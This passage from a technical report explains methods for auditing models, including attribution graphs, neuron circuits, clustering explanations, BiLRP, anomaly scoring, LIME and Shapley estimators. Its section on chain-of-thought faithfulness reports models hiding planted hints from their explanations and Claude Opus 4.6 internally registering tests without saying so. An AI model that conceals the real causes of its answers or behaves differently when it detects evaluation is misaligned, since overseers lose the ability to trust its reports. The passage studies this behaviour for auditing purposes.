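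Error nodes make the output match by construction, so what matters is how much of the graph they account for. In one representative graph for the small model, sparse features accounted for 80% of the inputs to nodes, weighted by the nodes' importance. On a stricter measure, which counts only paths that lead all the way back to the input text, the figure was 61%. When the model was asked for malicious software in a prompt with scrambled spelling, error nodes made up almost the whole graph over the scrambled text, and the researchers could not trace where the model's refusal came from.

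A more basic gap was that the graphs did not explain attention. Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked in which of three years the Second World War ended, and it correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because of a sparse feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but not how it had picked out 1945, because that happened in the attention layers. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the graphs to include explanations of attention patterns.

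The substitute may also work differently from the original. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same internal change in both models, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means identical directions). The differences grew with each further layer. The graphs are best seen as sources of hypotheses that interventions can test.

### Stronger results from 2026

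Arora and colleagues question whether a substitute model is necessary. They scored each neuron of Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model, with a variant of relevance propagation. To test a set of neurons, they held all the others at their average outputs and checked whether the model still gave the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one, as in "the parents are". About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce this behavior almost perfectly, and the same number of sparse features did no better. Because this method uses the original neurons, it has no reconstruction error.

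Ameisen and colleagues had found that neurons were clearly inferior to sparse features, but they selected the neurons by how active they were. Arora and colleagues selected them by their effect on the output, and this difference probably explains much of the disagreement.

They also repeated the Dallas example and found a circuit of 257 neurons. They hand-picked 23 that had informative descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the output of any group except "state" changed the model's answer. For most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single neuron changed the answer from the capital to the state. Still, the researchers write that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Their follow-up, *ADAG* (2026), automates the grouping and the descriptions.

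*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the network's weights instead of its activity. The method writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces and tries to find pieces such that any one input needs only a few of them. To check that the others are unnecessary, it searches for the combination of removals that would most damage the output, a much more demanding test than removing pieces at random. The method also covers attention layers, and the researchers understood the pieces well enough to edit by hand how the model predicts words for emotions. The model was small, with 67 million parameters and four layers. Loan networks are usually smaller still, so size may not be an obstacle there, but the evidence so far comes from text.

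The most useful results for auditing large models come from a method that describes their internal activity in ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to describe an internal state in words and a second to reconstruct the state from that description. The reconstructions capture 60% to 80% of the variance.

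The method helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native speaker of that language well before it produced any foreign words. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language. The data independently confirmed the cause that the post-hoc audit had suggested.

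The descriptions can also be false. They sometimes include details that are not in the text, such as a particular king when the text refers only to a dynasty. The researchers therefore look for themes that recur over several tokens, and check them in other ways. When they edited a description to replace a planned rhyme and fed the change back into the model, the poem changed as intended only about half the time. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an outside test, notes that even an implausible description is hard to prove false, since nobody has independent access to what the internal state represents.

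A related tool from Anthropic, the Jacobian lens, lists the words that an internal state makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the lens can show a model registering a bug in code or signs of a test before either appears in the output. The paper also finds that the lens cannot show most of the model's processing, so a factor's absence from the list is weak evidence that it played no part.

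### Whether stated reasons name the real ones

A language model can also produce a written explanation, either in its answer or in a chain of thought, which is text it generates before answering. This explanation is another output of the network, and only experiments can show whether it names the factors that changed the answer.

In a common experiment, researchers plant such a factor. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), the researchers record a model's answer to a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with an added opening sentence that begins "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is" and names a different option. They count only the cases in which the model switches to that option. Since nothing else in the question has changed, the added sentence is the likely cause of the switch, and the researchers can check whether the model's explanation mentions it.

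Explanations often fail this test. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a 2025 Anthropic study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged some types of hint as rarely as 25% of the time. For open-weight reasoning models, it reports that a keyword search found the hint in 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers, so someone who saw only the answer would usually not learn about the hint. The hints, models and scoring methods differ between the two sets of results, so the 87.5% does not show that models have improved since 2025.

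In other experiments, researchers cut the chain of thought short, insert a mistake or paraphrase it, and see whether the answer changes. If it does not, the answer probably did not depend on that text. *Lie to Me* (2026) summarises this work and concludes that faithfulness varies with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. It also describes a comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than their ordinary counterparts, though the comparison used only one kind of hint and one set of exam questions.

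Searching for mentions of the hint is an imperfect measure. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* points out that a chain of thought may mention the hint only in a final check, after other considerations have settled the answer. The paper also argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. An explanation that leaves out one cause may still describe the others correctly. But the omission can be serious for an auditor, particularly if the missing cause is one the lender must not use.

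Evidence from inside a model can expose some omissions in its text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs that Claude Opus 4.6 represented a conversation as a test when the model's text did not mention this. These signs were more common in actual tests than in ordinary use, and became rarer when the researchers made the tests more realistic. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) compares each sentence of a model's reasoning with a traced circuit. The circuits come from a substitute model, so a mismatch may reflect an error in the substitute rather than an unfaithful explanation.

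## Clusters and anomaly scores, where there is no label to check against

Some models trained without labels are easier to break down by feature than a neural network or even a random forest. But it is harder to show that their output was right, because the training data contain no outcome, such as a loan default, to compare it with.

### Dividing a k-means assignment by feature

Suppose that a lender uses k-means to sort its customers into two groups and offers each group different terms. The features are income and debts, both in units of £10,000. One customer earns £40,000 and owes £10,000, which gives the point (4, 1). The centre of group A is (5, 4) and the centre of group B is (2, 1). K-means assigns the customer to the centre with the smaller squared distance:

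$$d_A=(4-5)^2+(1-4)^2=10,\qquad d_B=(4-2)^2+(1-1)^2=4$$

The customer joins group B. Each distance is a sum over features, so the gap of 6 between the two distances can also be split by feature. Income contributes $1-4=-3$, which favours A. Debts contribute $9-0=9$, which favours B and outweighs income, so the debts put the customer in B.

Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues (2019), in *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks*, use the fact that the customer's own squared values cancel out of the gap, which leaves a linear function:

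$$\|x-\mu_A\|^2-\|x-\mu_B\|^2=2(\mu_B-\mu_A)\cdot x+\|\mu_A\|^2-\|\mu_B\|^2$$

Here $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the centres, and for this lender the gap is $36-6x_1-6x_2$. As with any linear model, the shares depend on the baseline. The shares of −3 and 9 use the point halfway between the centres, where the gap is zero, as the baseline. If the baseline is the centre of A instead, the shares are 6 and 18, and income now counts towards B because the customer earns less than the average member of A.

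With more than two groups, each rival centre has its own gap. Kauffmann and colleagues combine the gaps with a smooth version of the minimum, which gives most of the weight to the nearest rival, and then use relevance propagation to divide the result among the features. They can also explain each gap separately. For a handwritten 0, the pixels that distinguished it from a 1 differed from those that distinguished it from a 3.

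Sufficient reasons are also easy to check, as with any linear classifier, and take one simple calculation per rival group. For the customer above, an income of £40,000 guarantees group B only if debts always stay below £20,000.

Vardakas, Pitoura and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for k-Means and Gaussian Clustering*, give a formula for the nearest counterfactual. It projects the customer $y$ onto the boundary between the current group and the target group:

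$$z=y-\frac{y\cdot v-c}{\|v\|^2}\,v,\qquad v=\mu_B-\mu_A,\qquad c=\tfrac12\bigl(\|\mu_B\|^2-\|\mu_A\|^2\bigr)$$

The result is (4.5, 1.5), an income of £45,000 with debts of £15,000. This point is equally far from both centres, so the method has a setting that moves the counterfactual further into the target group. The user can also hold some features fixed; if income cannot change, debts have to rise to £20,000. The formula uses only the two centres and no other customer's data. With three or more groups, the counterfactual may lie closer to a third centre than to the target's, so the auditor should run the assignment again on the result.

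### The choices behind the distance

If the lender measures debts in units of £20,000 instead, every debt figure halves. The customer becomes (4, 0.5), and the centres become (5, 2) and (2, 0.5).

| Unit for debts | Distance to A | Distance to B | Income's share of the gap | Debts' share of the gap | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £10,000 | 10 | 4 | −3 | +9 | B |
| £20,000 | 3.25 | 4 | −3 | +2.25 | A |

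The customer has moved to group A, although nobody's income or debts have changed. Both breakdowns are faithful, but neither explains why the lender used one unit rather than the other. A decision tree avoids this problem because a test such as "debts below £25,000" gives the same result in any unit.

Analysts often derive the units from the data. *Explaining Black-Box Clustering Pipelines With Cluster-Explorer* (Ofek and Somech, 2024) gives a typical example in which an analyst divides each numerical column by its standard deviation, then compresses the columns into fewer dimensions before clustering. The unit then depends on how much other people's figures vary. If both standard deviations were £10,000 and the one for debts doubled, this customer would move from B to A even if both centres stayed the same in pounds.

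The usual algorithm alternates between assigning everyone to the nearest centre and moving each centre to the average of its members. Dasgupta, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2020) note in *Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering* that the final centres depend on other people's data in a complex way. The customer's assignment also depends on the number of groups, which someone has to choose. With three groups instead of two, there might be a centre at (4, 2), and the customer would join that group at a squared distance of only 1.

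A lender with a default model can choose between such options by checking which one best predicts defaults, but clustering provides no such check. Kauffmann and colleagues point out that internal measures of quality, such as how compact the clusters are, already depend on a choice of distance, while external measures need labels. They illustrate the difficulty by clustering messages from 20 mailing lists. The clusters matched the lists poorly, with a purity of 45%, where 100% would mean that no cluster mixed messages from different lists. But when they traced why two messages from different lists were clustered together, they found that both contained "evidence" and related words such as "court".

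The researchers argue that this counts in favour of the clustering. They may be right, since a mailing list is only one way to group messages, but a sensible explanation for a few messages is weak evidence about thousands. A lender has a better way to check its groups if it uses them for a specific purpose. If it charges group B more because it expects more defaults there, it can later compare the two groups' default rates.

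### Trees fitted to clusters

A lender could also assign customers to groups with a small decision tree that has one leaf per group. Dasgupta and colleagues call this a threshold tree. It gives each customer a short list of reasons, but it can't always reproduce the original groups. In the example, the boundary between A and B is the line on which income and debts add up to £60,000, but a tree with two leaves can test only one feature. Testing whether debts are below £25,000 keeps the customer in B, while testing whether income is below £35,000 moves the customer to A, even though both tests separate the two centres.

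One algorithm explains a finished clustering by building a decision tree. At each step it chooses the threshold that separates the fewest cases from their own centres, and it stops when each leaf contains one centre. Fitting an ordinary decision tree with the group numbers as labels can produce much worse clusters. Suppose two large clusters sit side by side and a third cluster has just two points, one far above each large cluster. An ordinary algorithm first separates the large clusters, which also splits the distant pair. With only three leaves, at least one distant point then has to share a leaf with a large cluster, and the clustering error grows without limit as the pair moves further away.

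Researchers measure the loss from using a tree by the "price of explainability", the worst-case ratio of the cost of the best tree-based clustering to that of the best unrestricted one. For k-means, the cost is the total squared distance from the cases to their centres. K-medians, a related method, adds up absolute differences instead.

For k-medians, Gupta, Pittu and colleagues (2023), in *The Price of Explainability for Clustering*, found almost the exact price. They analysed an existing algorithm, which repeatedly picks a threshold at random from those that separate at least two centres. With $k$ groups, it increases the expected cost by a factor of at most

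$$1+\Bigl(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1{k-1}\Bigr),$$

which is 2 for two groups and about 3.8 for ten. They also constructed datasets on which every threshold tree costs about $\ln k$ times as much as the best clustering, so no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. For k-means the price is higher, somewhere between the order of $k$ and the order of $k\ln\ln k$. Some datasets have a much better tree than these bounds suggest, but finding it may be difficult. Unless P equals NP, no fast algorithm can always get within a factor of about $\tfrac12\ln k$ of the best tree.

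Random thresholds are awkward for an auditor because two runs can give the same customer different reasons. *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (Kulkarni, 2026) reports that an AI research agent called Algorithmist proved in March 2026 that a deterministic algorithm can achieve the same factor for k-medians if the number of groups or the number of features is fixed.

Argov and Wagner (2025), in *SpEx*, measured how closely such trees match the original groups on real and synthetic data. They used the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. With k-means groups and a tree algorithm designed for k-means, agreement was between 0.77 and 1 on six datasets with at most 30 features. It was only 0.16 to 0.42 on four collections of images and texts, where neural networks had converted each item into 512 or 768 numbers. An ordinary decision tree scored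 lower on all four, and below 0.04 on three of them. Even a perfect tree would be of little use on these collections, because a person can't interpret a threshold on one of those numbers.

Trees with slanted cuts can reproduce any k-means clustering exactly, but each test then combines several features (for example, "income plus debts below £60,000"). The trees in *Explainable Evidential Clustering* (Lopes de Souza, Bakhti and colleagues, 2025) can instead return "A or B" for cases near a boundary where the original clustering was uncertain. The user decides how serious a mistake it is to give a vague answer instead of a definite one.

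A threshold tree explains an assignment fully only if the lender used the tree to make it. If the lender assigned customers by distance and an auditor fitted the tree afterwards, the tree is a different model. The auditor should at least check that it puts the customer in the same group.

### Descriptions of a whole group

Ofek and Somech's program, Cluster-Explorer, searches for rules that describe each group without changing the clustering. It favors rules with few conditions, high coverage (the share of the group's members who fit the rule) and low separation error (the share of people fitting the rule who belong to other groups). On a well-known income dataset, it described one cluster as people aged 16 to 35 with education levels from 4 to 13 on a numerical scale. The rule covered 92% of the cluster, and 4% of the people who fitted it belonged to other clusters.

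Such a rule helps a lender see what sort of customers are in a group, but it is much less useful to a particular customer. One person in the same cluster is 41, so the rule doesn't apply to her and can't explain her assignment. Even for customers who fit the rule, age may appear in it only because it correlates with features that had more effect on the distances. Ofek and Somech tested the program on 98 clusterings after filtering out poor ones, so the results may not carry over to groups that overlap heavily.

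*Disjunctive and Conjunctive Normal Form Explanations of Clusters Using Auxiliary Information* (Downey and Ravi, 2025) describes clusters using tags that the clustering algorithm never received. For a cluster of photographs, the description might be that every image contains a baby, a dog or a bicycle. Finding the shortest such description is NP-hard, though solvers can handle moderately sized problems. The algorithm did not use the tags to form the clusters, but they can still matter to an audit. If one tag, such as nationality, describes a cluster of a lender's customers almost perfectly, the lender may be treating people differently by nationality even though it never used nationality as a feature.

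### Similar images for the wrong reasons

Many models trained without task labels convert an image or text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which other programs then use. Two images count as similar if the dot product of their embeddings is large:

$$y=\sum_k \Phi_k(x)\,\Phi_k(x')$$

where $\Phi_k(x)$ is the $k$-th number in the embedding of image $x$. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020) introduced BiLRP, a method that divides this similarity among pairs of features, one from each image. For every number in the embedding, it runs relevance propagation on both images separately. It multiplies each feature's share in the first image by each feature's share in the second, then adds up the products over all the numbers:

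$$R_{ij}=\sum_k R_i^{(k)}(x)\,R_j^{(k)}(x')$$

Suppose two X-rays have embeddings (3, 1) and (2, 1), so their similarity is $3\times2+1\times1=7$. If the first number in each embedding comes entirely from a printed label and the second entirely from the lungs, the pair of labels contributes 6 and the pair of lungs contributes 1. The method scores pairs because a label in one image adds to the similarity only if something in the other image affects the same number.

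Two images of 224 by 224 pixels have 50,176 pixels each and about 2.5 billion pixel pairs between them, so researchers group the pixels into patches. The shares also depend on the propagation rules, as they do for a single output. *Insightful analysis of historical sources at scales beyond human capabilities* (2023) later used BiLRP on historical sources, and the survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) describes its use on models that compare texts.

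Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, used the method to look for models that are right for the wrong reasons. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from the people around it. The study later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (announced by the researchers' institute, BIFOLD, in *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*).

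They trained a classifier to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays using embeddings from PubMedCLIP, a model trained on radiology images and their captions. All the positive images came from a collection on GitHub, while the negative ones came partly from that collection and partly from a large archive of the US National Institutes of Health. The classifier's accuracy was 88.6%, counting both classes equally. It classified every archive image correctly but labelled 40% of the negative GitHub images as COVID-19.

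BiLRP suggested why, because in the pairs of positive images shown, the similarity came largely from text printed on the X-rays and not from the lungs. Such text would help to tell the two sources apart, but not to separate sick from healthy patients within the GitHub collection. The 40% figure is imprecise because the test set had only 25 negative GitHub images, and 10 errors among them are compatible with a true rate from about 23% to 59%.

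The experiment with photographs of trucks is stronger evidence, because it tested the explanation by changing the images. BiLRP indicated that CLIP, the general model on which PubMedCLIP is based, matched two garbage trucks partly by a logo in the corner. When the researchers inserted a logo into every test image, the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. When they removed the internal channels that responded most to text, accuracy on the images with logos rose to 85.0%. The logos barely affected two other models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which had matched the photographs by the trucks themselves.

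SimCLR and Barlow Twins had a different problem with fish. The explanations highlighted the people in the photographs and barely highlighted the fish. On images that contained people, with the classes rebalanced, accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% for SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% for Barlow Twins, compared with a drop of two points for a supervised model. The researchers attribute much of the difference to how the models learn. CLIP learns to match images with text, so printed words are useful to it, whereas SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to match different crops of the same image, and a person in the centre appears in most of those crops.

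People can therefore audit a model trained without labels, at least to some extent. Researchers used BiLRP to find the printed text without diagnoses or information about where the X-rays came from, and the same approach led to a repair that worked for CLIP. But a person had to recognise that printed text is not a sign of disease, and the researchers needed labels to measure the harm.

### What makes a case look anomalous

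The same study audited an anomaly detector for factory products. The detector stores photographs of products without defects and scores a new photograph by its squared distance to the most similar stored ones. It worked well for five of the 15 products in a public dataset, and the researchers analysed those five. They added a step that converts each photograph into patterns of coarse and fine detail and back. This leaves the score unchanged but lets relevance propagation divide it among levels of detail as well as pixels.

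Most of the score came from the actual defects, but a noticeable part came from very fine detail in the background. The researchers therefore simulated a harmless change in the factory's software by shrinking the photographs with a better method, which smooths out fine detail. Scores fell for all products, so fewer defective ones exceeded the threshold, and the share of defects missed rose from 4% to 26% even though image quality had improved. When the researchers blurred all the photographs before scoring them, the detector performed almost equally well with both shrinking methods. Auditors therefore have reason to record which software prepares the inputs, since changing it can reverse a decision even when the model and threshold stay the same.

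Many detectors' scores are easy to divide among the input features. An autoencoder's score is the sum of the squared differences between the input and its reconstruction, so each feature can be assigned its own squared difference. Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, use this rule and treat the reconstruction as fixed. But the reconstruction depends on all the features. Suppose two features are equal in normal insurance claims and usually close to 4, so an autoencoder replaces both with their average. A claim with the values 10 and 4 becomes 7 and 7. Each feature gets 9 of the total score of 18, although only the first value is unusual.

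The researchers compared attributions for three kinds of detector with marks showing where the defects were in product photographs. The worst mismatch was for toothbrushes. A neural-network detector had a 96% chance of scoring a random defective toothbrush above a random good one, but the similarity between its attribution and the marked defect was only about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. An autoencoder also correctly flagged a bottle with a large contamination at its centre, but the attribution highlighted fine details near the edge. The comparison cannot fully distinguish a detector that responds to the wrong pixels from an attribution method that describes the detector incorrectly. The researchers also give a mathematical reason for the mismatch in detectors that score a case by its distance to all past cases. With very many features, these distances become nearly equal, and the score is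 then approximately the squared distance to the average case plus a constant. A harmless difference from the average, such as the grain of a particular piece of wood, can therefore affect the score more than a small hole does.

Isolation forests are tree ensembles, so an auditor can use the exact methods for forests. Suppose that an insurer has four claims, for £1,000, £2,000, £3,000 and £10,000. A random threshold between the smallest and the largest isolates the £10,000 claim immediately with probability 7/9, because seven ninths of the range lies between £3,000 and £10,000. On average, that claim needs about 1.2 splits, and the £2,000 claim needs about 2.9. The forest averages the number of splits over its trees, and the usual score is

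$$s(x)=2^{-\bar h(x)/c(n)},$$

where $\bar h(x)$ is the average number of splits for case $x$ and $c(n)$ is the number expected for a sample of $n$ cases. TreeSHAP can divide $\bar h(x)$ exactly among the features, since it is an average of numbers stored in leaves. As with the log-odds of boosted trees, the shares do not convert into exact shares of $s(x)$, but they still explain the quantity behind the decision.

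Converting the amounts from pounds to pence makes no difference to an isolation forest, but taking their logarithms lowers the probability of isolating the £10,000 claim at the first split from 78% to 52%. A more serious difference from a supervised forest is that no outcome guides the choice of splits. The program picks features at random, so a rare but harmless postcode can contribute as much to a claim's score as a suspicious amount. TreeSHAP would correctly report the postcode's contribution, but the insurer would need other evidence to decide whether the postcode had anything to do with fraud.

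Investigating the flagged claims provides some of this evidence by showing how many were fraudulent. To estimate how much fraud the detector misses, the insurer also has to investigate a random sample of unflagged claims.

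## Methods that infer reasons from a model's answers

An auditor who cannot look inside a model can still submit altered versions of a case and compare the outputs. This works for random forests, neural networks and clustering models. The simplest tests show how changing a single input affects the output. Other methods fit a simpler model to many outputs, and their conclusions are less reliable when that model fits poorly.

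### Changing one feature and querying again

Suppose a lender's model refused a loan to someone with two missed payments. The auditor resubmits the file with no missed payments and everything else unchanged. If the model now approves the loan, the missed payments made the difference, given the rest of the file. This assumes the auditor is querying the version of the model that made the decision, and that the same input always gives the same output. The auditor can partly check both assumptions by resubmitting the original file first.

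If the model still refuses an applicant after the missed payments are removed from the record, those payments may still have mattered. A model might refuse anyone who has missed payments or a low income, so correcting only one would not help an applicant with both. Testing features in pairs would reveal this, but 20 features form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. The test also detects only the direct use of a feature. Changing an applicant's recorded ethnicity leaves the postcode unchanged, and the postcode may contain much of the same information.

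### Matched pairs

To find out whether a model treats a group differently, an auditor can repeat the test on many files. The auditor submits each file twice, changing only one attribute, such as sex. Suppose 460 of 500 pairs get the same decision, while the model refuses only the woman in 30 pairs and only the man in 10. If the model always gives the same output for the same input, each of those 40 pairs proves that sex changed the decision on that file.

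The auditor needs a statistical test when outputs also vary for other reasons, such as staff reviewing some applications. If sex made no systematic difference, the 40 pairs should split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur only about 0.2% of the time. The result applies to applicants like those in the files, so an auditor would learn little about low earners from 500 files with high incomes. When a system does not record the attribute, the auditor has to signal it indirectly, perhaps with a first name, which may also suggest age or social class.

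### Searching for a counterfactual

When the auditor doesn't know which features to change, a program can search for a change that works. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* describes a method that looks for the input $x'$ with the smallest value of

$$\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+\sum_k\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

where $y'$ is the desired score. The first term penalises missing that score, and the second penalises moving away from the applicant's own values. $\mathrm{MAD}_k$ is the median absolute deviation of feature $k$, which measures how much the feature varies from person to person. A given change therefore counts for less in a feature that varies a lot. The program starts from random values, improves them step by step, and raises $\lambda$ until the score is close enough to the target. Different starting values can lead to different counterfactuals.

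The researchers tried this on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their previous grade average, admission test score and race. They searched for changes that would give each student an average prediction. They first measured distance by plain squared differences. The data coded race as 0 for white and 1 for Black, but the search gave one white student a race of −1. When they allowed only 0 and 1, the same student needed a previous grade average of 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at 4. With the distance in the formula above, the only change the student needed was a higher test score, 34.9 instead of 18.3. The network was the same each time, so the "closest" counterfactual depends on how someone chose to measure distance.

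For both Black students in the example, the search changed race to white. This is evidence that the network's predictions for them depended on race, and an auditor can confirm it by changing race back and checking the score. The search did not change the white students' race, but the researchers warn that this does not show race was irrelevant to those students' predictions, since a counterfactual describes only some of the features a decision depends on.

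Even if querying the model confirms that a counterfactual changes the decision, a smaller change might also have worked, because the search can get stuck before finding it. The search follows the slope of the model's score, which gives no guidance for a random forest, so forests need a solver or trial and error.

### LIME

LIME summarises a model's outputs around one case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure:

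1. Divide the case into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of an image.
2. Remove parts at random many times, and record the model's score for each altered version.
3. Give each version a weight of $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is its distance from the original and $\sigma$ determines how quickly the weight falls.
4. Select a small number of parts and fit a linear model to the weighted scores. Its coefficients are the explanation.

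Explaining one prediction of a 1,000-tree forest using 5,000 altered versions of the input took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction of an image network took about ten minutes.

LIME assumes that a linear model describes the scores near the case reasonably well. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful explanation may not exist if the model is highly non-linear even in that region, but the auditor can measure the fit on the altered versions and report it. The choice of parts also limits what LIME can find. For example, a list of patches cannot explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro".

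LIME is useful for finding problems to investigate. In one of the researchers' examples, a classifier distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. For one post, LIME gave large weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. The researchers then checked the training data and found much stronger evidence than these weights. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

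The coefficients can change considerably with the settings. The network from the earlier section that scores people by their number of credit cards gives 0 for no cards, 3 for one, 2 for two, 1 for three and 0 for four. Consider someone with two cards:

- A line fitted to the scores for one, two and three cards has a slope of −1.
- A line fitted equally to the scores for zero to four cards has a slope of −0.2.
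- If the program can only keep the card count or set it to zero, as LIME does with words, the coefficient is +2.

An auditor therefore needs to know how the program made the altered versions and what $\sigma$ it used. The method also works poorly when the model returns only decisions. If the applicant is far from the threshold, the model may refuse every nearby version, which makes all the coefficients zero.

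### KernelSHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, prove that a regression much like LIME's gives exact Shapley values if it uses particular weights. For a group $S$ of the $M$ features, the weight is

$$\pi(S)=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|S|}\,|S|\,(M-|S|)}.$$

KernelSHAP samples groups of features. For each group, it keeps the applicant's values for those features, fills in the others from background cases, and averages the model's scores. It then fits a weighted linear model that predicts these averages from which features are in the group. The empty and full groups have infinite weight, so the linear model has to match the average background score and the applicant's score exactly.

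For the loan tree with independent features, arrears alone add 0.20 and a low income alone adds 0.15, but the shares must add up to 0.50. The closest fit is 0.275 for arrears and 0.225 for low income, the same Shapley values as before. With many features, the program can query only some of the groups, so the shares are estimates.

KernelSHAP fills in missing features as if they were independent of the known ones, so it estimates the interventional Shapley values, although Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with the conditional ones. At best, it divides the score among the features as exact Shapley values would, so the impossibility theorem for attributions also applies to it.

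### Trees fitted to a black box's answers

TreeSHAP is fast only for trees, but an auditor can fit trees to any model's outputs and run TreeSHAP on those. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, do this in four steps:

1. Sample groups of the applicant's features, and query the model with the other features set to the values of a reference person.
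2. Train boosted trees to predict the model's score from which features were in the group.
3. Compute the exact Shapley values of these trees.
4. Estimate the Shapley values of the trees' errors on the sampled groups, and add them.

The trees describe only one applicant, since their inputs are yes-or-no answers to questions such as "did this query keep the applicant's income?" The fourth step relies on the same additivity as TreeSHAP. If $v$ is the black box's value for each group and $g$ is the trees' prediction, then

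$$\phi_i(v)=\phi_i(g)+\phi_i(v-g).$$

Suppose the trees are correct on the loan example except when only the income is known, where they predict 0.30 instead of the true 0.45. The Shapley values calculated from their predictions are 0.35 for arrears and 0.15 for income. The 0.15 shortfall has Shapley values of −0.075 for arrears and +0.075 for income, and adding these gives the correct values of 0.275 for arrears and 0.225 for income.

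In practice the program estimates the correction from a sample, and the estimate is precise when the trees fit well. But trees usually fit their training data better than other data, so correcting them with the same queries would make the errors look too small. Witter and colleagues therefore divide the queries into ten parts, train on nine and correct with the tenth, and average the results over all ten choices, which removes the bias. Using all the queries for both training and correction is faster, but the error with trees is typically 1.8 times as large.

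They compared the methods on eight datasets using 40 queries per feature, or 800 for a model with 20 features. The new method's average squared error was 6.5 times lower than KernelSHAP's and 3.4 times lower than that of the best earlier method. The practical gain is smaller than these ratios suggest, because KernelSHAP was already fairly accurate. Its typical error (the square root of the average squared error) was about 3% of the overall size of the Shapley values, compared with about 1% for the new method. KernelSHAP was more accurate with very few queries. These query counts assume a single reference person. Averaging over 200 background cases would raise 800 queries to 160,000.

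In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to interactions between features. They derived a fast way to compute exact interactions from the fitted trees, and their method had lower errors than earlier ones on 54 datasets, with both small and large numbers of queries. But for interactions, the correction can add more error than it removes, because its random error grows quickly with the number of features involved. They recommend the correction mainly for models with fewer than 30 features. With more features, it needs far more than $n^{k-1}$ queries, where $n$ is the number of features and $k$ the size of the largest interactions. For interactions among three of 100 features, that means far more than 10,000 queries.

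Many of the tests on tabular data used boosted trees as the black box, which may favour a method that imitates the black box with trees. Thies and colleagues acknowledge this, but report that the advantage persisted on several kinds of neural network. Witter and colleagues also used neural networks for their smaller datasets. An auditor can therefore get good estimates of a neural network's Shapley values from queries alone. The proofs that exact values are hard to compute still hold, because the computed values are exact only for the fitted trees.

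*SurrogateSHAP* (2026) applies the same idea to image generators, to divide credit among contributors of training data. Its trees predict how the generator would perform with data from different groups of contributors, and TreeSHAP then calculates each contributor's share of the credit.

### A surrogate for the whole model

A global surrogate imitates the model for all applicants. Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, introduced TREPAN, which builds a decision tree from a neural network's answers:

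1. Label the training cases with the network's classifications instead of the true outcomes.
2. Choose the leaf with the most room for improvement, which is the share of cases that reach it times the share of those on which tree and network disagree.
3. Invent further cases that would reach this leaf and query the network about them, until there are at least 1,000 from which to choose a test.
4. Add the test and repeat, until each leaf almost certainly contains one class or the tree has 15 tests.

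An ordinary decision tree has few training cases left near the bottom, so the last tests are often poor. TREPAN avoids this problem because it can generate as many cases as necessary.

A tree's accuracy is how often it is correct, and its fidelity is how often it agrees with the network. On US Congress voting data, the tree agreed with the network on 95.9% of test cases and was correct on 90.8%. Fidelity on the four datasets ranged from 85.7% to 95.9%.

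A surrogate with high fidelity may still fail to explain a refusal. Suppose a model refuses 50 of 1,000 applicants. A surrogate that approves everyone agrees with the model on 950 applicants, or 95%, but explains none of the refusals. A second surrogate might refuse the same 50 people and another 50 whom the model approved. Its fidelity is also 95%, but half of its refusals don't match the model's. The auditor should therefore first check that the surrogate refuses the applicant in question, then calculate agreement separately for refused and approved applicants.

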